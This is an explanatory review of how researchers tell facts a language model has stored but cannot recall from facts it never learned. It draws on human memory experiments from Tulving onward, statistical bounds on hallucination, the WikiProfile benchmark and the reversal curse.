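# Telling stored but inaccessible knowledge from absent knowledge in language models

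## Stored, reachable and missing knowledge in people and in language models

A large language model is a computer program that learns to continue text by training on a very large body of it. It picks up facts in the process, and people often ask it factual questions without giving it a document to consult. Some of its answers are wrong, and a wrong answer alone does not show whether the model lacks the fact or has stored it but failed to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The right answer is Oasis. A model that names another band may have stored nothing linking Oasis to the Boardwalk, because its training text barely mentioned the concert or because the model was too small to retain the detail. Or it may have stored the link but failed to retrieve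 it for this question, in which case it might answer correctly if asked where Oasis first played.

Psychologists faced the same ambiguity in human forgetting. A 1966 experiment gave them a way to resolve it and the terms that researchers now apply to machines.

### The 1966 experiment

After hearing a long list of familiar words, a person can write down only some of them. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, asked why the person can't recall the rest. The memory traces might have decayed, later words might have pushed them out, or the traces might have been intact but the person could not find them.

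They tested 948 high-school pupils around Toronto during ordinary class periods and kept the complete records of 929, nearly all of them aged 15 to 18. Each class heard one tape-recorded list of 12, 24 or 48 words, sorted into categories of one, two or four words, making nine kinds of list. Each category's name came just before its words, such as "crimes" before treason and theft, or "weapons" before bomb and cannon. The pupils were told that they had to remember the words and could ignore the category names, but not what form the test would take. Straight after the list, half of each class wrote down the words they remembered in a booklet of numbered blank lines, and the other half used a booklet that gave the category names with blank lines beside each.

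Pupils who had the category names recalled more words on all nine lists, and the difference was statistically reliable on eight of them. The gain grew with the length of the list and shrank with the number of words per category. It was largest for the list of 48 words from 48 different categories, where pupils with the names recalled about 35 words and pupils without them about 16, a gain of 126%. Tulving and Pearlstone found that pupils with the names recalled words from more categories, but not more words from each category they remembered at all. On the lists with two or four words per category, that average was 2.32 in both groups.

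The extra words must have been in memory all along, because both halves of a class had heard the same list under the same conditions and were treated differently only once they opened their booklets. The two halves should therefore have stored much the same words, apart from small differences in ability. Average scores on a practice list ranged from 8.8 to 10.1 words between groups, which is far too little to account for a gain of twenty. The word "crimes" also does not contain the word "treason", so a pupil who wrote "treason" beside it either remembered it from the list or made a lucky guess.

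Tulving and Pearlstone therefore estimated how much of the gain could come from lucky guesses. They used the list with the smallest reliable gain, which had 24 words in six categories. Pupils given the category names wrote 17.7 words on average, of which 15.1 were right. Pupils without the names wrote 14.6, of which 13.4 were right. In earlier studies, people had listed whatever members of a category came to mind, and those results suggested that a word on this list had about a 5% chance of being named. At that rate, the 3.1 extra responses would include 0.16 correct words if they were all guesses. The pupils gained 1.7 correct words, more than ten times as many.

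This result leads to a distinction that the rest of the subject relies on. Information is *available* if it is stored in memory, whether or not the person can currently recall it. It is *accessible* if the person can produce it in response to a given question or cue, where a cue is anything added to the question that may help the person answer. A correct answer that was not a guess shows that the information was available, but a failure does not show that it was absent, because a better cue might have brought it out. The pupils had therefore stored at least as many words as they recalled with category names, though some of the words that no pupil wrote down may really have been gone.

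### Which cues work

The tape in that experiment had included the category names next to the words. *Associative Encoding and Retrieval* (Thomson and Tulving, 1970) tested whether this mattered. Students studied words such as BLACK, each with a weakly related word such as "train". In word-association norms, strong cues, such as "white" for BLACK, led people to give the target word 42% of the time on average, and weak cues such as "train" only 1%.

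In the second of three experiments, whether a cue helped students recall a word depended on how they had studied the word. Students first went through two lists in which the test cues were the ones they had seen at study, and they recalled 18.3 words out of 24. The experimenters then switched the cues without warning. Students given strong cues, such as "white" in place of "train" for BLACK, recalled about 5.5 words, no better than the 7.1 recalled by students given no cue. Among students who had studied the words alone, the same strong cues raised recall from 11 words to more than 16.

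Thomson (1984) admits in *This Week's Citation Classic* to having designed these experiments to expose Tulving's foolishness, but the results supported Tulving. In the first experiment, however, strong cues helped somewhat after study with weak ones (13.9 words against 10.7), which the strict form of the hypothesis rules out. Thomson and Tulving suspected that some students had ignored the weak cues. The argument continued for decades. In 2002 Higham re-examined the design by separating what people retrieve from what they are willing to report, and a response, *Encoding specificity manipulations do affect retrieval from memory*, appeared in *Acta Psychologica* in 2005.

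Tulving and Thomson formulated this idea in 1973 as the encoding-specificity principle, which holds that a cue helps to the extent that the person stored it together with the item. Koriat (2000), in *Control Processes in Remembering*, recounts their finding that people who had studied "cold" alongside "ground" could produce "cold" when they saw "hot", but then sometimes failed to recognise it as a word from the list. This means that recognition is not always easier than recall.

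A later correction matters for anyone who wants to apply the principle. A cue has to match the target, but it also has to match the target better than it matches everything else. Poirier, Nairne and colleagues (2012), in *Memory as Discrimination*, express this as a ratio. If $s(X, E)$ is the similarity between a cue $X$ and a stored item $E$, the chance of retrieving item $E_1$ is

$$P(E_1 \mid X) = \frac{s(X, E_1)}{s(X, E_1) + s(X, E_2) + \dots + s(X, E_n)}$$

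If a cue has a similarity of 0.8 to its target and 0.1 to a single rival, the target is recalled with probability 0.89. If a richer cue raises both similarities to 0.9, that probability drops to 0.5, even though the cue now matches the target better. In four experiments, Poirier and colleagues taught people which sets of cues went with which target. Some cues belonged to one target and others were shared between two. Adding a shared cue at the test made the test more like the learning situation, but could still slow people down. Similarly, "British rock band" fits both the right answer to the question about the Boardwalk and hundreds of wrong ones.

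### What a language model stores and how it answers

A language model stores everything it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that determine what text it produces from a given input. In the long first phase of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of documents, and training adjusts the parameters to improve those predictions. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one. The model keeps no copy of the documents to consult, so it retains a fact only to the extent that the fact changed its parameters, and nobody can read a list of facts directly from them. In a shorter phase that follows, called instruction tuning, developers train the model on examples of requests and good responses so that it answers a question when it might otherwise have continued the document.

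The model answers by computing a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling picks tokens at random in proportion to their probability, so repeated runs can give different answers. Suppose that, for the question about the Boardwalk, a model gives a wrong band a probability of 0.4 and Oasis 0.3. Greedy decoding would give the wrong band every time, while sampling would give Oasis in about three runs out of ten. The phrase "the model's answer" can therefore be ambiguous. Calderon and colleagues, for instance, drew eight responses to every question and graded them all.

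A closed-book question is one that the model must answer from its parameters alone, without documents or search. A wrong answer to such a question is a *recall failure* if the model has stored the fact and *ignorance* if it has not. The more familiar term "hallucination" means a fluent, false answer stated as fact, and it covers both cases.

### How far the comparison holds

The case for borrowing from psychology is partly mathematical. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, argue that retrieval, rather than storage, is the main limit on human memory, and that brains and transformers (the network design behind today's language models) can both be described as key-value memories. Such a memory keeps the content (the value) separate from its address (the key), much as a book's index is separate from its text. It compares a query with all the keys and outputs a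 blend of the values, weighted by how well each key matched. Content can therefore remain intact in the memory even when a poorly matched query fails to retrieve it.

They extend the description to ordinary layers of a network, using a result that Irie and colleagues had proved earlier. A linear layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$. Training on example $n$ adds to $W$ a term made from that example's input $x_n$ and an error signal $e_n$. The output for a new input is therefore

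$$xW = xW_0 + \sum_n (x \cdot x_n)\, e_n$$

where $W_0$ is the matrix before training. Every past example contributes its error signal, in proportion to how closely the present input resembles it. Gershman and colleagues conclude that the layer never forgets a training example, though access to it may lapse. That is too generous as an account of facts. The layer holds only the sum, and if later training adds terms that cancel an earlier one, no question will recover what the earlier one contributed. The formula does show why resemblance to the training text should matter for recall. It cannot certify that any particular fact has survived.

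Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, tested the idea on working models. A transformer's attention layers compare each token's query with the keys of the tokens before it and pass on the matching values. The team ran pairs of similar prompts of equal length and replaced the values from one prompt with those from the other, leaving the queries and keys unchanged. The models then tended to answer as though they had received the prompt that the new values came from. Dinh and colleagues liken this to hallucination, where a match succeeds but delivers the wrong content, and contrast it with ordinary forgetting, where the match would fail with the content intact. But the values are computed from the words of the prompts, so swapping them transfers what the prompts were about along with anything the model had learned on the subject. The experiment therefore provides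 little evidence about where a fact from pretraining is stored.

The behavioural likeness is easier to defend, and Calderon and colleagues claim only this functional parallel. They do not suggest that models remember by human processes. The two kinds of memory differ in several ways that change what an experiment can prove.

Models are easier to test than people in one respect, because testing a person's memory alters it. Tulving and Pearlstone gave every pupil a second test with category names, and those whose first test had only blank lines recalled more than before on eight of the nine lists. The researchers declined to analyse this result closely because the first test might have changed what the pupils had stored. Koriat describes people who spent an hour a day trying to recall the names of their high-school classmates and were still finding new ones after ten hours; each session may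 have helped the next. A model's parameters stay fixed while it answers, so a researcher can ask the same question a thousand times, each in a fresh conversation, then add a cue and ask a thousand times more. This compares one model with itself on a single fact, whereas Tulving and Pearlstone had to compare two halves of a class.

The next difference makes models harder to assess than people. When the pupils could not recall a word, they mostly left the line empty. Across all 929 answer sheets, Tulving and Pearlstone counted only 73 words from outside the categories on the list. A person may also report that a name is on the tip of the tongue, or feel sure of recognising it. A model will usually name a band, in the same even prose whether the fact is inaccessible or absent, so the observer has no blank line to use as evidence.

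The 1966 experimenters wrote the lists themselves and could be certain that every pupil had heard every word. Pretraining collections, by contrast, are vast and often secret, and even a document known to be in one may have left no usable trace. The type of memory being tested also differs. The pupils all knew the word "cow" before they came to class, and the test was whether they remembered hearing it on that tape. The question about Oasis concerns a general fact, which a model might piece together from other things it has stored. Tulving and Pearlstone could use a table of word associations to limit how much of the pupils' recall might be guessing. No such table exists for a model trained on a good part of the internet, and an informative cue may give it enough to work out an answer that it never stored.

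### Why the cause of an error matters

Missing facts and stored but inaccessible facts call for different remedies. If a fact is missing, developers can train on more text or build a larger model. Failing that, they can let the model search documents or train it to decline to answer. Prompting a model harder for a fact it doesn't hold will mainly produce more confident inventions. If the fact is stored but the model can't recall it, a larger model may be a poor use of money, since Calderon and colleagues find that size improves what models store more than what they can recall. They suggest instead later training that improves the use of stored facts, and extra computation before the answer.

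Document search helps whether knowledge is inaccessible or missing, but the diagnosis still matters because, as Calderon and colleagues argue, models need facts in their parameters for speed and fluency, and for combining knowledge across contexts. The diagnosis also matters for privacy, where search doesn't help. Dinh and colleagues studied model memory because regulators increasingly expect developers to be able to remove personal information from a trained model. A model that no longer answers a question about someone may have lost the information, or may still give it in response to a different question.

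## What would show that a fact is absent

A wrong answer does not show that a fact is absent from a model, even though a right answer that was not a guess shows that the fact is stored. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, 2019) made this point about the fill-in-the-blank prompts that researchers then used to measure models' knowledge. A model might fail to complete "Obama is a ___ by profession" but correctly complete "Obama worked as a ___", so any one prompt gives only a lower bound on what the model has stored. Searching automatically for better prompts and combining their answers raised accuracy on a standard set of questions from 31.1% to 39.6%. The new figure is also a lower bound, and it does not show how much further better prompts could raise accuracy.

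### Do people ever lose a memory?

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether people lose memories at all or only lose access to them. Elizabeth and Geoffrey Loftus examined the question in *On the Permanence of Stored Information in the Human Brain* (1980). The best-known evidence for permanence came from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who electrically stimulated the brains of awake epilepsy patients and believed he had brought back old experiences. As quoted in *The Myth About Wilder Penfield's Brain Zapping* (2025), Loftus and Loftus object that only 40 of 1,132 patients gave responses that might have been recovered memories, and that even the lifelike ones looked like reconstructions or inferences. In *Misinformation effect*, Pickrell, Bernstein and Loftus count five complete episodes among those 40, some of which were ruled out by other evidence.

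Hypnosis supplied better evidence, but only about forgetting that a hypnotist had suggested. *Reconstructing Memory through Hypnosis* (Orne, Whitehouse and colleagues, 1988) describes how a hypnotist can suggest that a person forget something and later lift the suggestion. The memory then returns, so it cannot have decayed. But when hypnosis seems to bring back something forgotten in the ordinary way, it may only have made the person more willing to report details they were unsure of. Even a genuine recovery shows only that one forgotten item survived, which is not enough to establish the permanence theory that all of them do.

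Researchers have also struggled to prove that a human memory is lost. In 1978 Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed people slides of a car accident that included a stop sign, then asked some of them a question that mentioned a yield sign. Many of these people later said they had seen a yield sign, which suggested that the question had damaged the original memory. McCloskey and Zaragoza disputed this in 1985 with experiments that Pickrell and colleagues recount. When people chose between the original item and the suggested one, 72% of those who had not been misled were right, compared with 37% of those who had. When they chose between the original item and one that nobody had mentioned, 75% of those who had not been misled were right, compared with 72% of those who had.

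An invented example shows how the first test could mislead. Suppose 44 of 100 people remember the stop sign and 56 never noticed it. Without the misleading question, the 56 guess and half are right, for a total of 72 correct answers. With the question, all 56 may pick the yield sign because they remember reading about one. The score then drops to 44, though nobody has lost a memory. Later experiments did find some real memory impairment, and Pickrell and colleagues think the revised test may be too insensitive to detect it.

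Researchers still dispute whether forgotten memories are lost from storage or only inaccessible. *Default mode network connectivity predicts individual differences in long-term forgetting* favours loss from storage, but notes that researchers infer forgetting only from failed retrieval, which makes it hard to tell what went wrong. In *Two case studies of very long-term retention*, Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues (2021) lean towards the view that undisturbed memories are permanent, but call this hypothesis "probably untestable and unverifiable" because retrieval after a long delay can fail for many reasons other than loss.

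*From Augustine of Hippo's Memory Systems to Our Modern Taxonomy* explains that Warrington and Shallice took variable performance in patients with brain damage as the sign of a problem with access rather than damage to the knowledge itself. This rule partly carries over to language models. If a model answers correctly under one wording and wrongly under another, it has probably stored the fact. But under greedy decoding, a model will give the same wrong answer to the same question every time, whether or not it has stored the right one. Consistent errors are therefore weak evidence that a fact is absent unless the question has been varied.

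### Facts that a model cannot have stored

It is often easier to be sure that a model has not learned a fact than that it has, because researchers can choose facts that cannot have reached its parameters. These facts serve as controls. If a model passes a test on 30% of them, it passes roughly 30% of the time without having stored the fact.

Invented people and places are the simplest controls. If an experimenter makes up a novelist and assigns her a birthplace at random, any model that picks the right town has guessed. But real facts are easier to guess than random ones, because a real novelist's name, language and subject are clues to where she was born, and a model can use them even if it has never come across her. Random assignment removes these clues, so this control tends to understate how often a model can guess real facts correctly.

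Events that happened after the training data ends are real, so they keep the patterns of real facts. But the model may have had information about them, because developers may add newer text in later phases of training, and some facts, such as the host city of an Olympic Games, are public years in advance.

The cleanest control is a model trained from scratch on text that leaves out chosen facts. A second model, trained on the same text with those facts included, provides the comparison. Because training from scratch is expensive, researchers can do this only with fairly small models, which they often train on made-up biographies.

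If a model's developers publish its training text, a researcher can also search it and count how often each fact appears. A count of zero makes absence likely but not certain, since a search can miss a paraphrase, a translation or a row in a table. A low positive count is harder to interpret, because the model had little chance to learn the fact but may still have learned it.

### Rare facts and the expected rate of error

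Counting facts in the training text also lets researchers predict how many errors to expect. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on errors for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

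Their theorem assumes that each question $c$ has one correct answer, drawn uniformly at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other question. The training data consists of $N$ examples, each pairing a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know", and the model later faces questions from the same distribution. A *singleton* is a question whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, and the singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$ is the number of singletons divided by $N$. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

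$$\mathrm{err} \ \geq\ \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. $\delta$ measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model's own outputs have a probability above a threshold with how often the training examples do. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the model's predictions.

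If 20% of the training examples are singletons and $N$ is 100 million, the last two terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model must get at least 18% wrong. With a million examples, these terms subtract much more, and the guaranteed minimum error falls below 8%.

An estimate by Alan Turing links facts seen once to the rate of error. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. Many singletons therefore imply many questions about facts that never appeared in the sample. The theorem estimates how much ignorance to expect across a whole collection of questions, but it does not identify which errors result from that ignorance. Nor does it show that models fail to store what they read once, because the bound holds for every learning method, including one that perfectly retains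 each birthday it has seen once.

The bound assumes that facts follow no pattern, and few facts are as patternless as birthdays. It also applies only to calibrated base models, meaning models straight out of pretraining. Kalai and colleagues stress that a model can avoid these errors altogether by saying "I don't know" often enough, but it will no longer be calibrated. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which proved an earlier version of the theorem, also showed that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that tend to appear more than once, such as references to books and articles. Models have been notorious for inventing such references, so those errors need another explanation. Possible explanations include failed recall and a model too weak to store the reference.

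### How much a pass or a failure is worth

Bayes' rule gives the strength of a single test result. Take an invented set of 1,000 facts, of which a model has stored 500. The test is a question with four options. The model passes on 80% of the facts it has stored and, by guessing, on 25% of those it has not. That makes 400 passes on stored facts and 125 on absent ones, so the chance that a passed fact is stored is

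$$P(\text{stored} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.25} \approx 0.76$$

Of the 475 failures, 100 concern stored facts. After a failure, there is therefore still a 21% chance that the fact is stored, which is far too high to conclude that it is absent.

The 25% guessing rate is correct if the model picks among the four options at random. *The repetition of errors in recall*, a review of memory experiments, warns against assuming this of people, who retrieve their guesses from memory. A model, too, may rule out two of the options because they don't fit the question. The next table varies only the guessing rate.

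| Chance of passing if the fact is absent | Chance it is stored after a pass | Chance it is stored after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 17% |
| 25% | 76% | 21% |
| 50% | 62% | 29% |
| 70% | 53% | 40% |

A pass is almost conclusive evidence that the model has stored the fact if the guessing rate is 1%, which is realistic for many questions without answer options, but it barely changes the estimate if the rate is 70%.

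No failure in the table is that decisive, because even in the best row the model fails on a fifth of the facts it has stored. For a failure to be conclusive, the test would have to succeed almost always when the fact is stored, and the researcher would have to know that it does. Researchers can estimate the guessing rate from control facts, but to measure the 80% success rate they need a collection of facts that the model has certainly stored. The usual evidence that a fact is stored is that the model produced it on some other test, so the collection leaves out stored facts that no test has reached. If the true success rate were 30% instead of 80%, a failure would leave a 48% chance that the fact was stored, only slightly less than the 50% before the test.

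If the model fails again when the question is reworded, that is further evidence that the fact is absent, but weaker evidence than it seems. In the original example, two failures would lower the probability that the fact is stored to about 7% if they were independent. They seldom are, because whatever keeps the model from retrieving the fact under one wording may well do so under another.

### What a run of failures proves

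Sampling the same question many times gives a firmer result about a narrower matter. Suppose the model has a fixed chance $p$ of answering correctly on each sample. The chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The values of $p$ that would make such a run less than 5% likely can be ruled out with 95% confidence, and what remains is

$$p \ \leq\ 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \ \approx\ \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The upper bound on $p$ is about 3% after a hundred failures and 0.3% after a thousand. Since a random guess at a birthday succeeds 0.27% of the time, even a thousand failures don't rule out a model that does slightly better than chance. The samples must also be independent random draws. Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, so a thousand runs count as one sample. And since $p$ applies to only one wording of the question,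 $n$ must be counted separately for each new cue.

In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tried to show that facts are missing from models. They took 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, wrote one question about each fact in Arabic and one in English, and sampled eight answers to each question from each of five open models. They labelled a fact unknown if fewer than a quarter of the valid answers were right. Depending on the model and language, 67% to 93% of the facts were labelled unknown.

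Eight failures on a single fact prove little, since the exact upper bound on $p$ is still 31%. The combined results are more informative. Between 91% and 98% of the unknown facts produced no right answer in eight samples. If all of these facts had the same chance of success, and it were much above 1%, more of them would have produced at least one right answer.

Aijaz and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is missing, not just hard to extract. They also report that a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal states, can separate known facts from unknown ones before the model answers. But their labels come from the models' answers, so the probe may be separating facts the model can retrieve from those it can't. Neither finding rules out that a better cue would have retrieved the facts. They partly concede this, writing that the gap is real for practical purposes whichever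 explanation holds.

Aijaz and colleagues' other argument is that different models fail on the same facts. For pairs of models from different families, the facts unknown to both made up 75% to 91% of the facts unknown to either. Much of this overlap is expected because the models failed so often. Two models that each missed a random 85% of the facts would overlap by 74%. The overlap was above chance in every pair, but either a common gap in the training data or facts that are hard for every model to recall would produce that result. Aijaz and colleagues did not examine the training data, and they note that open models routinely train on Arabic Wikipedia, so the models may well have been trained on many of these facts without retaining them.

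Grading errors can also make knowledge look absent. In a pilot with 200 facts, accepting alternative forms of the answers raised the number counted as known in English from 6 to 30. Even in the final version, most of the automatic grader's errors were rejections of correct answers. The reference answers were more reliable. An audit of 1,500 found none that the source text contradicted, which puts the rate of such errors below 0.2% by the $3/n$ rule.

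### Two meanings of "stored"

Whether absence can be proved depends partly on what "stored" means. It can mean that training left a trace of the fact in the weights, whether or not the model can use it. It can also mean that the model would give the right answer under some suitable cue. Koriat describes Tulving's view that remembering is a joint product of the trace and the cue. On that view, a fact can be stored in the first sense but not the second, because a trace that no cue matches produces nothing.

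Absence is a matter of degree under the trace reading, although the reading appears to make it a yes-or-no question. If two models are trained identically except that one is also trained on an article about the Boardwalk club, their weights will differ, and in the barest sense that difference is a trace of the article. But the weights would differ even if neither model could ever connect the club with Oasis, so this bare sense counts almost everything in a model's training data as stored. A useful definition has to depend on how much the trace reveals about the answer.

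*Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) formalizes the disposition reading using a threshold $\epsilon$ of at least one half. Knowledge is prompt-agnostic if the probability of the right answer is above $\epsilon$ for every wording of the question, unanswerable if it is below $\epsilon$ for every wording, and prompt-sensitive if it is above for some wordings and below for others. Calling a fact absent is then a claim about every possible wording, but a researcher can try only a few. The threshold also matters. If the best prompt for the Boardwalk question produces "Oasis" 40% of the time, the fact counts as unanswerable, even though picking at random from hundreds of bands would be right far less often.

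Calderon and colleagues use the same kind of definition. They count a fact as encoded if more than half of a model's graded responses are right on at least one of two tasks that restore the text around the fact. They accept that both tasks may miss an encoded fact, and suggest this as one possible reason models sometimes fail both and then answer correctly after reasoning.

A suitable cue must neither contain the answer nor give enough hints for the model to work it out. If a prompt containing the word "Oasis" were allowed, the fact would count as stored in every model. Control facts, which the model cannot have stored, offer a way to test a type of cue. If that type of cue also produces right answers about control facts, success with it is weak evidence of storage.

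Even with that restriction, the disposition reading makes absence a matter of degree for real facts. The model produces some facts in response to a bare question, needs a page of context to produce others, and has not produced the rest with any method tried so far. An invented novelist's birthplace is absent on either reading. For a fact that the model may have read, failed tests can show at most that, with a stated set of cues and number of samples, it did no better than it does on facts it never had.

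## Restoring the context in which a fact was learned

The category names that helped Tulving and Pearlstone's pupils came from the same tape as the words they had to remember. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is the pretraining text that contained the fact. If a model gets a question wrong on its own but answers correctly after reading the original passage up to the point where the answer appeared, it may have stored the fact all along. Calderon and colleagues built a set of test questions called WikiProfile around this idea. They concluded that the strongest models they tested had stored almost every fact in it, and that most of those models' remaining errors were failures of recall.

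### Building the test

Calderon and colleagues took their facts from Wikipedia because developers are likely to train models on it. They sampled the opening summaries of 10,000 pages and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, for most of the remaining work. Gemini marked the names, dates, numbers and other entities in each summary and picked up to three that could serve as answers. The text before an answer had to allow only one correct completion, and the answer had to be hard to guess and unlikely to change. Of 33,709 candidates, 12,031 passed further checks, and the team kept 5,000 of these, balanced by topic and type of answer.

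Gemini then wrote questions about each fact. It dropped the whole fact if any question was vague, gave its answer away, or had several answers when checked against Google Search. The researchers manually reviewed 237 facts on which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43. The finished benchmark has 2,150 facts.

Each fact comes with ten tasks. One published example concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. In the completion task, the model receives the Wikipedia text as far as the word "bassist" and has to continue it. The contextual question gives the same background, also without Paterson's name, but ends by asking for the name.

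Four closed-book questions leave the passage out. Two are *direct* questions, which ask for the item that comes later in the Wikipedia text (here, the bassist), and two are *reverse* questions, which ask for the earlier item (the band that Paterson helped to form). Each pair has one version close to Wikipedia's wording and one that is more conversational. The last four tasks repeat these questions as multiple choice, with four options each.

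The team ran 13 models with and without thinking (text that a model generates for itself before it answers) and sampled eight responses to every task, about 4.5 million in all. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each response as correct, incorrect, partly correct or other, where "other" covers refusals and irrelevant replies. The grade of a question $q$ ignores the last two labels:

$$g(q) = \frac{\text{correct responses}}{\text{correct responses} + \text{incorrect responses}}$$

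Three correct responses, one incorrect and four refusals therefore give a grade of 0.75.

### Encoded facts and known facts

Calderon and colleagues call a fact $f$ *encoded* if the model passes at least one of the two tasks that restore the Wikipedia text, and *known* if it passes all four closed-book questions. A pass is a grade above 0.5. If $E_f$ is the pair of context tasks and $Q_f$ the four closed-book questions, then

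$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

They always test encoding without letting the model think first, since it might otherwise work out an answer it never stored. They test knowledge both with and without thinking. The combinations give five profiles, which the next table illustrates with the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. The direct questions ask where Oasis first played, and the reverse questions ask which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

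| Profile | After the Wikipedia text | On the four closed-book questions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Names the Boardwalk | Passes all four without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Names the Boardwalk | Passes all four only with thinking |
| Recall failure | Names the Boardwalk | Fails at least one, even with thinking |
| Encoding failure | Does not name it | Fails at least one, even with thinking |
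| Inference without encoding | Does not name it | Passes all four only with thinking |

In the last case, the model might recall that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played, and combine the two facts. For fewer than 0.5% of facts, a model passed all four questions without thinking but failed both context tasks. Calderon and colleagues attribute this to noise.

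### What the models had stored

The strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly. The table gives figures for three leading models and for Gemma 3, Google's family of open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The last column is calculated from the first two.

| Model | Encoded | Encoded and known without thinking | Share of encoded facts known without thinking |
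|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8% | 23.6% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 6% |

Thinking recovered some of the facts that the models could not recall directly, but Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 still had recall failures on 11% to 12% of all facts.

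Within the Gemma family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose from about 13% to 40% when the models answered without thinking. Larger models were still better at recalling what they had encoded. The last column of the table shows that the smallest could recall only 6% of its encoded facts, and the largest 47%. Recall failures rose as a share of all facts because the small models had encoded few facts, so they had few to fail to recall. Calderon and colleagues infer that a larger model stores more without necessarily getting better at recalling it, but these results support only the narrower claim that encoding came close to its maximum first.

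### Rare facts

Language models make more mistakes about obscure subjects, and WikiProfile suggests that this is mostly because they have trouble recalling facts they have stored. Researchers have usually assumed that the models never stored those facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages in their sample with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 percentage points. It directly recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. The recall gap was much larger than the encoding gap in ten of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which had often failed to encode the rare facts.

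For Gemini 3 Pro, about 35 of every 100 rare facts were encoded but not directly recalled, and only five or six were not encoded. By this test, failed recall is the main source of its errors on rare facts. Rarity may still have a considerable effect on storage, because encoding was so close to 100% that the gap between rare and popular facts had little room to grow. The model failed to encode rare facts about eleven times as often as popular ones, while its recall failures were only 2.4 times as common for rare facts. Page views are also only a rough measure of how often the training text states a fact, and Calderon and colleagues expect that a more direct measure would show stronger trends.

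### Facts asked in reverse

The other pattern in the recall failures concerns the order in which a model learned the parts of a fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" may be unable to produce A when given B. They made up celebrities so that they could control the order, and trained versions of GPT-3 on short sentences about them, such as one saying that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* was Uriah Hawthorne. When the description came first in training, as it does here, the largest GPT-3 gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions. Given the names, it produced the right description 0.1% of the time. For celebrities whose names had come first, it was right 50% of the time in the trained order and never in reverse.

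Berglund and colleagues varied the model size, added paraphrases, enlarged the dataset, and included facts about other celebrities in both orders, but none of these changes made the models generalise to the reverse order. The same kind of model can easily reverse a sentence in its prompt.

They also found signs of the problem in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When asked to name the child of each of those parents, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

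These results seemed to show that the knowledge was absent. After the training on invented celebrities, the right name was no more probable in the reverse direction than a random one, so the training had left no measurable trace in that direction. Early on, researchers also attributed the failure to the way models learn. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in text, got about 80% of one type of reversed question right, while Llama, which learns to predict the next token, got none. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, greatly reduced the problem by training models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. If a model can answer only after different training, it probably lacked the link from B to A before.

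Calderon and colleagues reinterpret the reversal curse as a failure of recall. In WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer. GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and the reverse questions for 74%. When the models chose from four options instead, nine did better on the reverse questions and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model with no link from the Boardwalk to Oasis should struggle in either format.

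But a model can pick the right option without that link. If "Oasis" is one of the choices, the model can start from it, recall that the band first played at the Boardwalk, and match this to the question. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found evidence of this with invented celebrities. After training on sentences that put the name first, six models correctly answered only 0.3% to 3.9% of open reverse questions, but 65% to 78% when given four options.

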